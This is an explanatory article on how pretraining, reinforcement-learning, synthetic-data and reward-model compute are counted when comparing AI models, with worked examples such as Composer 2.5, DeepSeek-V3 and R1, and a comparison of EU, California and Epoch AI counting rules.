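# Counting post-training, reinforcement learning and synthetic-data compute when comparing AI models

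## How training compute is measured and which stages use it

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to produce an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each an addition or multiplication of two numbers. The count for a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, often has 25 digits or more. Researchers and regulators use training compute to compare models, but the figure they have often covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now also use a good deal of compute in later stages, so two models with equal published figures can differ severalfold in total training compute.

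Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which means anyone can download its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Cursor, which makes programming software, used it as the starting point for its closed model Composer 2.5, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*. A list of original pretraining runs would therefore show the same compute for both models. But Cursor's *Composer* page attributes 85% of Composer 2.5's compute to Cursor's own later training, which includes reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and training favours the attempts that score well. If the other 15% made the base model, Composer 2.5 took about 6.7 times the compute of its base. For the previous version, Composer 2, a Cursor executive said the base accounted for about a quarter of the compute, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built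 on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), which makes the total about four times the base. These shares do not isolate RL, because Cursor's later training also includes more text prediction on code.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, may have used as much compute for RL alone as for pretraining on its Grok 4 model. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) describes RL "at pretraining scale", and a launch slide suggested that the model had the same pretraining compute as its predecessor, Grok 3, and about as much again in RL. If so, counting only pretraining compute makes the two models look equal, although Grok 4 used nearly twice as much compute in total. Lambert (2025), in *xAI's Grok 4*, warned against treating the slide as precise because its vertical axis has no labels.

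### Why people compare models by compute

Compute predicts how well a model learns to predict text. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models of many sizes and measured their loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text it did not train on. When model size and data were chosen well for the budget, loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, over eight orders of magnitude of compute. Within that range, ten times the compute therefore cuts the loss by about 11%.

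Training compute is also a practical measure for comparing models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, points out that developers settle the rough amount before training begins, that auditors can check it afterwards, and that it is comparable across organisations. This comparability matters most when comparing open-weight models with closed ones, because outsiders can examine the design of open-weight models but usually not that of closed models. A ratio of compute can also be converted into time. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate a twofold difference equals about five months of growth.

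Compute is not a measure of ability. Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, took about twice as much compute as the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 but does clearly worse on benchmarks. Epoch AI attributes the difference to DeepSeek's better architecture and perhaps better data. The curve that Kaplan and colleagues fitted describes text prediction, so it can't be used to compare the effect of a FLOP of pretraining with that of a FLOP of RL.

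### How developers make a model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a forward pass, the model runs the tokens of a passage through its parameters and predicts what follows each one. Generating text takes a series of forward passes, because each new token depends on the ones before it. Updating the model also requires a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change to improve the result.

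In pretraining, software repeatedly runs the model on text and updates its weights. The model generates none of this text itself. DeepSeek-V3 was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

Mid-training comes next. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term lacks a standard definition, and uses it for a phase on more specialised data, typically shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, list its purposes as mathematics, coding, reasoning and the handling of long texts. The model still processes text and updates its weights, so compute is calculated the same way as for pretraining. Developers draw the line between the two stages in different places, so two figures labelled "pretraining" may not cover the same work. DeepSeek reports its extension to long texts separately,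 the developers of the open model Olmo 3 count theirs under pretraining, and Cursor calls its own stage "continued pretraining".

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to predict text, as pretraining does, but on a much smaller set of example tasks with good answers. Training often passes over the examples more than once. For DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3, Epoch AI puts the final fine-tuning set at about 6.4 billion tokens. Two passes over that set total less than a thousandth of V3's pretraining tokens. Some developers add a round of preference training, which uses pairs of answers to teach the model to favour the better one.

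In reinforcement learning, the model starts to generate its own training material. For R1, the model wrote a group of answers to each question in a batch. Software scored the answers, for instance by running tests on code or checking a final result, and then updated the model to make the better ones more likely. DeepSeek repeated this for about 8,000 steps. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. Cursor reports rollouts of hundreds of thousands of tokens for coding agents, which run commands and edit files as they work. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes independent groups of machines for generation and training. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) found that generation took more time and energy than the updates did in the development of Olmo 3.

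Alongside these stages, developers use compute for data generation and experiments, which help to make the new model without training it directly. In data generation, a model, often a different one, writes examples or tasks for the new model to train on, and is not itself updated. Experiments can include any of the stages, run on models that the developer never releases. Before settling the recipe for Composer 2, for example, Cursor gave a smaller model from the Qwen family three different amounts of continued pretraining, then put each version through the same short fine-tuning and the same RL run. Cursor wanted to learn whether better text prediction led to higher scores in RL, and it did.

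### Counting operations

The annex to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose AI models lists the two standard ways to estimate training compute. The choice between them matters legally because a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose a systemic risk under the EU's AI Act, and providers must document how they estimated the compute, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

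The first method counts the arithmetic from the design of the model. In a forward pass, each parameter in use takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass costs about twice as much, so 4 more. Hence the usual rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

"Active" matters because many large models are mixtures of experts: they hold many specialised blocks of parameters and send each token through only a few. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion work on any one token. Its pretraining compute is then

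6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

which Epoch AI rounds to 3 × 10^24. Someone who used the total parameter count by mistake would get a figure 18 times too high.

The rule is an approximation that leaves out most of the compute used by attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones. This compute grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore it because they trained on passages of 1,024 tokens. Epoch AI estimates that attention in DeepSeek-V3 uses about as much compute during generation as the rest of the arithmetic once the text reaches about 5,000 tokens, and long rollouts go well past that length.

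### Counting chip time

The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the most FLOP per second a chip can perform. It depends on the number format, since chips handle shorter numbers faster. Utilisation is the share of that peak that the job achieves. It falls well short of 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from each other. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs, and *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports a measured 39–42% for two small models.

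DeepSeek-V3 was less efficient, with utilisation of about 23%. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.664 million hours of pretraining on Nvidia's H800 chips, or 9.6 billion chip-seconds. Epoch AI takes the chip's peak speed as 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second in the 8-bit format that DeepSeek used. At that speed, the chips would have done 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and the operation count above is 23% of that. Experts on different chips have to exchange data for almost every token, which slows training. An analyst who had only the chip-hours and assumed the typical utilisation of 30–50% would have estimated 4.3 to 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, 1.3 to 2.2 times the operation count.

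Utilisation is harder to estimate for RL. Generating text one token at a time leaves chips idle while they fetch data from memory, which lowers utilisation, as *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) explains in its own cost estimate. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15–35% utilisation for pretraining and fine-tuning on H800s. For RL they give 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix, which suggests how little people outside the companies know about it. Because utilisation differs between stages, a share of chip-hours is not the same as a share of FLOP. If pretraining runs at 25% and RL at 10%, RL does only 40% as much arithmetic as pretraining in the same number of hours on the same chips. Cursor's 85% figure has no stated unit, and it would mean different things in hours and in FLOP.

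### What each estimate leaves out

Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because that avoids guessing at utilisation. But the token count in most technical reports covers only pretraining, so the resulting compute estimate does too. This hardly matters for DeepSeek-V3, where the extension to long texts took another 119,000 chip-hours and post-training took 5,000, together adding under 5% to pretraining. It matters more for DeepSeek-R1, which has the same architecture and pretraining run as V3. The calculation therefore gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for both models, although Epoch AI estimates that the first phase of R1's RL added about a fifth of that.

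Leaving post-training out of compute counts was once reasonable. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, excluded fine-tuning from its FLOP counts because it was hard to estimate and took only a small fraction of the compute used in pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU AI Act was being drafted. The same arithmetic also works for later stages. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) applies it to each stage using that stage's token count, and adds forward passes for the rollouts in RL. *mSFT* (2026) did much the same for OLMo 2, a predecessor of Olmo 3, and found that SFT made up only about 3% of post-training compute, with preference training and RL making up the rest. Outsiders usually don't know how many tokens the later stages used.

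Chip-hours do not have this weakness, because they cover everything that ran during the period measured. But developers choose that period, and their practice varies across three open-weight releases that give a breakdown by stage: DeepSeek-V3, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, and a model for Indian languages described in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026).

| Model | Pretraining, mid-training and long-text extension | Post-training | Scope of the reported time |
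|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 99.8% of chip-hours | 0.2% | Official training only; no earlier research or ablations |
| Olmo 3 32B | 84% of days (47 of 56) | 16% | Includes repeated post-training runs and evaluations |
| Indic reasoning model | 66% of chip-hours | 34% | No tests, discarded runs, retries or ablations |

The post-training column ranges from almost nothing to a third, partly because the reports count compute differently. The Indic figures start at continued pretraining and omit the compute used to train the base model, which inflates the share of every later stage. Of the post-training hours in those figures, RL accounts for only 763 and SFT for about 17,200. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports elapsed time on a cluster of 1,024 H100 chips. During post-training, the team ran each stage several times to find good settings, so the reported time overstates the compute used for the final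 run alone.

Training hours can leave out some of the work. The Olmo 3 team used about 4.9 million chip-hours on the Frontier supercomputer to generate synthetic data, compared with roughly 1.4 million on the H100 cluster for the 32-billion-parameter model. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Frontier uses a different make of chip and its data served the whole Olmo 3 family. Still, a reader wouldn't guess from the 56 days that so much other work was done. V3 was also trained partly to imitate the reasoning of an R1-series model, but DeepSeek's cost table has no line for producing that material.

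For closed models, analysts often know neither the number of training tokens nor the hours of hardware use. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours by scaling up from what it knew of Grok 3, using public statements from xAI that it describes as often vague. When it lacks even that much information, it may infer compute from benchmark scores, using a curve fitted to models whose compute is known. These estimates already assume a relationship between compute and ability, so they can't be used to measure it, and Epoch AI advises leaving them out of such analyses. Even the estimates it marks "confident" have a 90% interval of a factor of three in either direction. An uncounted RL stage as large as pretraining would only double the total, which is well within that range, but a missing stage always makes the estimate too low, while ordinary estimation error can go in either direction.

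## Deciding which compute to include

Which stages an estimate should include depends on its purpose. A company that wants to repeat another developer's training run needs to know the compute used in that run. Someone who wants to know how much compute it took to discover the training recipe needs a larger total that includes failed experiments. Each of the four boundaries below includes all the compute in the rows above it.

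| Boundary | Compute inside it | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | Text prediction, up to the point where the developer ends the stage | Comparing base models |
| Final training run | Pretraining, mid-training, fine-tuning and RL (rollouts and updates) that produced the released model | Cost of repeating the recipe with the data and reward models already in hand |
| Final run plus inputs | Also synthetic data generation, and the training and running of reward models | Cost of repeating the recipe from nothing; nearest match to capability |
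| Development compute | Also experiments, failed runs and models that the developer never released | Cost of finding the recipe |

A reward model is a separate model that scores the attempts of the model being trained. Laws that use compute as a trigger set their own rules for which compute counts. Most include at least the final training run and at most that run plus the compute used to produce its inputs.

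Pretraining compute is still a good basis for comparing base models. For models that predate large-scale RL, it is also nearly all the compute in the final training run. For recent models, it can be a small part of that total, as with Composer 2.5.

The compute count for the final training run has to include the rollouts as well as the updates, because without rollouts there is nothing to update on. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is an extreme case. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move in its practice games and only 10^11 to train on that move, according to a study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, written to advise the European Commission. Counting only the updates would have missed more than 99% of the compute. Language models don't search through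 possible moves this way, so their ratio of generation to training compute is far lower, but their rollouts should be counted for the same reason.

In doubtful cases, the study proposes counting a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Generating rollouts meets the second condition, because the model generates them in its current state and another model would learn less from them. Creating a standard dataset meets neither condition, because any developer could train on it.

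That test leaves out most synthetic data, which is reasonable for measuring one training run but less so for explaining why one model is better than another. A developer can improve a model by using compute on better data or better scoring instead of longer training, and for Microsoft's phi-4 the data took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining. The final run plus inputs therefore tracks capability more closely than the final run alone. But one dataset often serves several models, as with the Olmo 3 family, so whoever is counting has to decide how much of its compute to assign to each.

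Experiments are even harder to assign to a single model. Denain and Wu describe the final training run as the last step of a long exploration, and note that people discussing the cost of training a frontier model often mean only that step. Total development compute, including experiments, is the right measure for judging how much compute a newcomer would need to reach the same point without help. It's a poor basis for comparing two models, because lessons from an experiment carry over to later models and, once published, to competitors.

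### How Epoch AI counts

Epoch AI's database lists models' training compute, but Epoch AI has described its counting rule in two ways. The database's documentation defines the main figure as total training compute, including pretraining and any pretrained base model used as a component. Fine-tuning compute has a separate column. A note to an article that Epoch AI wrote with Google DeepMind staff describes the rule as an unweighted sum of pretraining and post-training compute that excludes ancillary uses such as synthetic data generation.

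These descriptions can lead to different totals. Under the documentation, training counts as fine-tuning if the developer calls it that, or if a pretrained model clearly enters a distinct phase of training. RL on a finished base model meets the second condition, so on a strict reading its compute belongs in the fine-tuning column. Under the rule in the note, it belongs in the main total. For DeepSeek-R1, the main figure would be 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP on the strict reading and about 4 × 10^24 with the first phase of RL included. For Composer 2, the main figure would be about four times as large under the note's rule as on the strict reading.

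Which column the compute goes in also depends on the developer's wording. When a company trains on code after its main corpus, the compute goes in the main column if the company calls this training the last part of pretraining, but in the other column if it calls it fine-tuning. Anyone who takes figures from the database should therefore check both columns, and how Epoch AI made the estimate, before treating the main figure as a total.

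### What the laws count

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that training compute is currently the most suitable metric for identifying models that deserve regulators' scrutiny, since it correlates with capabilities and risks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats it in its *Issue Brief* as a useful stand-in until better measures mature, and as one possible trigger for testing capabilities directly. A rough count is good enough for deciding which models to scrutinize or test. Comparing two models, however, requires the ratio of their compute, which a counting rule that is harmless in a law can distort.

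The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define training compute in two ways, so the same model can have two correct totals. For an ordinary general-purpose model, training compute is the compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. To determine whether a model passes the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the provider has to estimate a wider total, the cumulative training compute. Under a recital of the AI Act, this total includes compute used for methods meant to improve the model before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

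The Commission's general rule for the wider total is to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. Providers may leave out:

- evaluations and other tests that only measure the model
- research that helped only through what people learned from it
- the training of reward models and other auxiliary models
- the training of a teacher model whose outputs the new model learned from
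- the generation of synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- the repetition of calculations to save memory

RL rollouts appear to count towards the cumulative total. The guidelines don't name them but do include the forward passes that generate private synthetic data, and a rollout is text that a model generates and then trains on. It's less clear that rollouts count under the narrower definition, because generating them contributes to a parameter update only by supplying the training data.

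The EU's exemption for public synthetic data affects comparisons between open and closed models. The Commission exempts this data because a provider may be unable to tell it from other public data. But if two developers do identical work and only one publishes its synthetic data, the other has the higher compute count. If all of the Olmo 3 team's synthetic data is public, none of the 4.9 million chip-hours used to produce it would count in the EU, while a closed developer that did the same work would have to include them all.

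The European Commission accepts compute estimates within 30% of the true figure and counts every operation equally, whatever the number format. Its guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases enforcement on the interpretation in them, and it has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

California's SB 53 has a higher threshold, 10^26 operations, and a simpler definition. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the total includes initial training and any later fine-tuning or modifications. RL on a trained model is a modification, so it should count. The 2023 US executive order, since revoked, similarly added pretraining and post-training compute together. Epoch AI and its co-writers note that the order left out synthetic data, and that regulatory frameworks in general miss the compute used for reward models.

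| Rule | Fine-tuning and RL | Synthetic data | Training of reward models | Base model from another developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, documentation | Fine-tuning in its own column | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Included |
| Epoch AI, article note | Included | Left out | Probably left out, as an ancillary use | Not mentioned |
| EU guidelines, cumulative total | Included | Included unless public | Left out | Included |
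| California's SB 53 | Included | Not named | Not named | Apparently included, as initial training |
| US executive order of 2023 | Included | Left out | Left out | Not mentioned |

These differences affect a model's legal position only when the model is near a threshold. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining and another 4 × 10^24 for RL. Pretraining alone is under the EU threshold, but the total of 1.2 × 10^25 is over it. Such cases may be common for a while. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

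### Reward models

When ordinary software can't score an attempt, developers often use a reward model, whose quality can greatly affect the result. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers credited a "universal verifier" and reward models for their system's gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

Developers use compute for a reward model when they generate example answers for it to learn from (sometimes millions), when they train it, and when they run it on the rollouts. The EU exemption covers only the training. Running the reward model contributes to the main model's capabilities, so under the general rule it should count. The experts in the Joint Research Centre collection proposed nearly the same rule. If the scoring model stays fixed while the main model trains, they would count its running but not its training. If the two models train together and each depends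 on the other, they would count both, whereas the Commission's exemption makes no exception for that case.

A simple case shows how much can depend on this. Suppose a developer uses a reward model and also a value function, which is a network that predicts how well an unfinished attempt will turn out. Suppose both are as large as the main model, and ignore attention. The costs per token, in FLOP per active parameter, are then roughly:

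| Step | Cost | Final training run | EU cumulative total | Final run plus inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the rollout | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Updating the main model | 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scoring with the reward model | 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Updating the value function | 6 | No | No | Yes |
| Total | 16 | 8 | 10 | 16 |

The widest total is twice the narrowest, even without counting the compute used to train the reward model. The last column treats the value function as another scoring model. The totals would be closer together with smaller auxiliary models, and they would be the same if software did the scoring and there were no value function. Two developers with equal RL compute on the narrow count may therefore have used quite different amounts of hardware.

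Sometimes the choice makes no practical difference. The Joint Research Centre experts worked through the preference training of Tülu 405B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. A pool of outside models and Tülu itself answered a set of prompts, another model graded the answers, and training favoured the better answer in each pair. The experts excluded the prompts, answers and grades, because another developer could reuse them. They counted the training and also the passes through a fixed reference copy of Tülu, whose outputs are useless for training any other model. The counted part comes to

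8 × 405 billion parameters × 150 million tokens ≈ 5 × 10^20 FLOP,

against about 4 × 10^25 for the original model's training. Someone could multiply the preference training by a hundred without changing the total noticeably.

For this reason the experts suggest that developers need not itemise techniques that together make up less than 20% of training compute. They chose this figure to be just above the measurement error. Across 23 models, estimates from hardware and estimates from operation counts differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, and taking the geometric mean of the two reduces the typical error to about 18%. The same cut-off is sensible for someone comparing models if they have some evidence that the omitted parts are small. They often can't assume that RL compute is small for recent models.

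### Discarded runs and discarded data

Under the EU guidelines, whether discarded work counts depends on its role. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100, because it needed them all to find the best 10. If a data-generation experiment fails and the developer throws away all the results, it may leave the experiment out. The Joint Research Centre experts would similarly leave out experimental branches of training, which they see as contributing more to the field in general than to one model.

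Model merging complicates this because it combines the parameters of several trained models into one. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 100 units of compute, then runs RL on it four separate times, using 20 units each time. If the developer releases only the best of the four resulting models, the final training run is 120 units. If it averages all four, every run contributes to the released parameters and the total is 180. Development compute is 180 in both cases, because the developer did the same work. Adding up the compute for four complete models would give 480, because the base would be counted four times. The experts recommend counting the shared base once and adding the compute used on each branch.

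Choosing the best of four runs resembles choosing the best 10 of 100 samples, so one could argue that the three unused runs should count too. One could also argue that the developer only learned from them which settings to use. The Commission's examples don't cover this case. For comparing models, it's simpler to leave unused runs out of the final training run's compute and report them under development compute, as long as the same rule applies to both models.

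### A base model shared by several releases

A base model's compute belongs in the total of every model built on it, but should be counted only once in the total for a company, a country or a year. Adding up the totals for individual models counts it more than once when they share a base model. For example, adding DeepSeek-V3's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to R1's 4 × 10^24, which already includes V3's compute, gives 7.3 × 10^24. DeepSeek used only about 4 × 10^24 for the two models because it pretrained once.

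The European Commission partly avoids this problem by treating the large pretraining run, and everything the same provider later builds on it, as one model. Under this definition, V3 and R1 would probably be one model at different stages, with a compute total that grows over time. This suits a regulator, who wants a developer's obligations to continue through each update. It's less useful for comparing releases, since V3 and R1 have very different abilities and a reader will want a figure for each.

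Under the guidelines, a different company that does the later work becomes the provider of a new model if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if not. The Commission wrote in 2025 that few modifications would reach the one-third mark at that time.

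Composer 2 far exceeds the EU's threshold of one-third of the base model's training compute. Its base, Kimi K2.5, has 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes continued pretraining on mostly code, a shorter phase on passages of up to 256,000 tokens, brief fine-tuning, and then large-scale RL. If the base accounts for a quarter of the total compute, Cursor's own training used three times as much as the base, or nine times the EU threshold. Cursor later trained Composer 2.5 from the same K2.5 checkpoint instead of building on Composer 2.

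The table below sets the compute behind the K2.5 checkpoint at 1 and uses the shares Cursor has given. It assumes that the base share covers all the compute Moonshot put into the checkpoint.

| What the comparer counts | Kimi K2.5 checkpoint | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original base only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cursor's later training only | 0 | 3 | 5.7 |
| Base plus later training | 1 | 4 | 6.7 |

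The first row suits studies of base models. The second measures the compute Cursor itself had to pay for, which is also what another company would need to repeat the work, since anyone can download K2.5. The third is the final training run, and is the best of the three for relating compute to ability. It is also the total under the EU rule on inherited parameters, before adding any private synthetic data. The third row sums to 11.7, but the compute actually used was 9.7, because the sum counts the base three times.

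Inherited compute can also push a model over a legal threshold. Composer 2 would pass the 10^25 FLOP threshold if its base took more than 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. With 32 billion active parameters, the base would reach that level after about 13 trillion training tokens, fewer than DeepSeek used for V3. At that level, counting only the base's compute would put the model at a quarter of the threshold.

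The Joint Research Centre experts proposed a looser rule for models assembled from several existing ones. Under this rule, a mixture of experts built from ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, would have a recorded compute of 10^25 FLOP, that of the largest model, instead of the sum, 10^26. They reasoned that such combinations mostly reuse existing abilities, but conceded that a developer could exploit the rule to hide compute. The Commission chose to include the compute behind all the combined parameters. This question doesn't arise for a model with a single base, such as Composer 2.

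Cursor's report also shows why hardware records may not match any of the four boundaries. The rollouts for Composer 2 ran on clusters provided through a partner company, Fireworks AI, while the updates ran on a separate training cluster. An estimate from the training cluster's hours would leave out all the rollouts. An estimate from every chip in use would include the regular evaluations that Cursor ran during training, which the EU guidelines exclude. Neither would include the experiments on a smaller Qwen model, which belong to development compute. The simulated coding environments ran on ordinary processors, whose work the usual formulas for training compute don't count.

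Synthetic tasks raise a similar question for Composer 2.5. Cursor trained it on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. In some of these tasks, the model had to rebuild a feature that an agent had deleted from a working codebase. The agent's compute falls under inputs, while the model's attempts to rebuild the feature are rollouts and part of the final training run. If Cursor's 85% share includes the agent's work, 6.7 is slightly too high for the final training run.

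Cursor also says it is training a much larger model from scratch with "10x more total compute". If Cursor means ten times all the compute used for Composer 2.5, the new model will take about 67 times as much compute as the K2.5 checkpoint, or about 57 times as much if Cursor means ten times only its own share.

### Using the same boundary for both models

For most comparisons between an open-weight model and a closed one, the final training run is the best choice. It includes RL, and it avoids having to divide datasets and experiments among several models. Where a comparer knows the compute for data generation or reward models, they can report it on a separate line, so that a reader who cares more about capability can add it. The comparer should state four things with the result:

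- which stages the figure covers
- whether it includes a base model from an earlier release or another company
- whether RL includes rollouts as well as updates
- whether the original data was in FLOP or chip-hours

Counting different stages of compute for two models can create a gap where none exists. For example, two models might each use 100 units of compute for pretraining, 50 for RL and 30 for data generation. The first is open-weight, and its developer publishes the parameter count and the number of pretraining tokens, so an analyst calculates 100. The second is closed, and the analyst has only an estimate of the chips in use over the whole period, which leads to 180. The closed model then appears to have used 1.8 times as much compute. With frontier training compute growing fivefold a year, that ratio would equal a lag of more than four months.

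This mistake is easy to make because open-weight releases often include the details needed to count operations, while analysts of closed models may have only hardware information. Hardware-based estimates can't separate one use of compute from another, as the Joint Research Centre experts point out. The closed model's figure can also be the narrower one, if the open developer reports every stage and the analyst guesses only the closed model's pretraining. When one figure covers fewer stages, the comparer can remove the extra stages from the other, or estimate the missing stages and give the result as a range. Removing stages is safer if the question is about base models. If it's about finished models, the comparer has to estimate the missing stages, because removing RL from both figures would hide any difference in how much RL compute each developer used.

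## What developers disclose about reinforcement-learning compute

Most frontier developers have said little about how they train reasoning models, as Epoch AI noted in May 2025. These models learn through RL to work through a problem at length before answering. Figures for RL compute alone are still scarce. Developers more often give one figure for all of post-training, a ratio between two models, or an upper bound on total training compute.

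The ratio of RL compute to pretraining compute varies widely in the available figures. For Phi-4-reasoning, a small open-weight model from Microsoft, RL used less than 0.01% as much compute as pretraining. For Grok 4, RL used about as much as pretraining, if xAI drew its launch slide to scale.

In the latest disclosure about closed models, an Anthropic co-founder said in December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A follow-up post clarified that the figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong. DeepSeek's model card for V4 (2026), the successor to V3, gives no figure for training compute.

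The table separates what developers disclosed from what outsiders estimated. Each share is relative to the same model's pretraining compute, and a dash marks a cell without a figure.

| Model | What the developer disclosed | Source | Share implied by the disclosure | Outside estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chip-hours: 5,000 for all post-training | *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | 0.2% | – |
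| Olmo 3 32B | Time: 9 of 56 days for all post-training, with repeated runs | *Olmo 3* | 19% | – |
| Indic reasoning model | Chip-hours: 763 for RL | The model's technical report | About 2% of continued pretraining | – |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | Chip-hours: 140,000 for RL | Nvidia, cited by Epoch AI | – | Under 1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Settings: RL steps and attempts per step | Microsoft, cited by Epoch AI | – | Under 0.01% |
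| gpt-oss-120b | Chip-hours: 2.1 million, stages unclear | OpenAI's model card | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V4 | No compute figure in the model card | DeepSeek | – | – |
| Composer 2.5 | Share: 85% of all compute in Cursor's own training | Cursor | Up to 570%, with continued pretraining included | – |
| o1 and o3 | Relative chart: o3 at ten times o1 | OpenAI, cited by Epoch AI | – | 1–30% |
| Grok 4 | Relative chart without a scale | xAI | About 100% | – |
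| GPT-5 | No compute figure | – | – | 10–200% |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Ceiling: under 10^26 FLOP in total | IT之家 | – | – |

Only three of these disclosures isolate RL from the rest of post-training, and all three concern open-weight models with small RL stages.

### Open-weight models

Dollar figures for training are often chip-hours multiplied by a rental price. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* multiplies 2.788 million H800-hours by an assumed $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. *Olmo 3* applies the same price to its H100-hours and gets $2.75 million. At that price, post-training cost about $10,000 for V3 and $440,000 for Olmo 3, although V3 took twice as many chip-hours overall.

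Part of this 44-fold difference comes from what the two teams counted. The nine days for Olmo 3 include repeated runs and evaluations. Evaluations took up a larger share of compute in post-training, partly because reasoning models write long answers. DeepSeek's 5,000 hours would occupy its cluster of 2,048 chips for less than two and a half hours. The 5,000 hours also exclude the RL behind the R1-series models that V3 learned from. So the 0.2% figure covers the post-training that DeepSeek did on V3 itself, but not all the RL compute that V3's reasoning depended on.

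Nvidia gave a separate figure for RL on Llama-Nemotron Ultra, a reasoning model that it developed from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. To convert the 140,000 H100-hours into operations, Epoch AI assumed a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and utilisation of 30%:

140,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 × 0.3 ≈ 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP

The original Llama model took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, so the RL stage comes to about 0.4% of that. The true share could be higher, because Nvidia generated the rollouts in an 8-bit format, which doubles the chip's peak speed, or lower, because RL may run at well under the assumed 30% utilisation. It stays under 1% across the plausible range, from 0.06% at 5% utilisation to 0.8% if all the work ran in 8-bit format at 30%.

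The share is low partly because the base model was large. The same RL stage would be 4.5% of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining compute. A comparison of how much RL two models had should therefore include the FLOP as well as the share.

For Phi-4-reasoning, Epoch AI worked from the training settings in Microsoft's technical report. Microsoft ran 90 RL steps, each with 64 problems and 8 attempts per problem, which makes about 46,000 attempts. At 10,000 tokens each, the model generated about 460 million tokens. It has 14 billion parameters, so the usual rule gives

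6 × 14 billion × 460 million ≈ 4 × 10^19 FLOP.

The attempt length is the least certain number here, because Epoch AI read it off the middle of a graph. The factor of 6 also covers only the updates. Adding 2 to it for generating the attempts raises the total to about 5 × 10^19. Even if the attempts were ten times as long, RL compute would still be less than about 0.1% of pretraining compute.

Before RL, Nvidia fine-tuned Llama-Nemotron on data generated by DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft fine-tuned Phi-4-reasoning on data generated by OpenAI's o3-mini. Epoch AI estimates that R1's own RL used about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, four times as much as Nvidia used. A developer can thus get high scores with little RL of its own by training its model on the outputs of one that had more. Epoch AI concludes that good benchmark scores don't reveal how much RL compute a model had, and that these two models may be weak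 evidence about those that advanced the frontier, such as o1 and o3.

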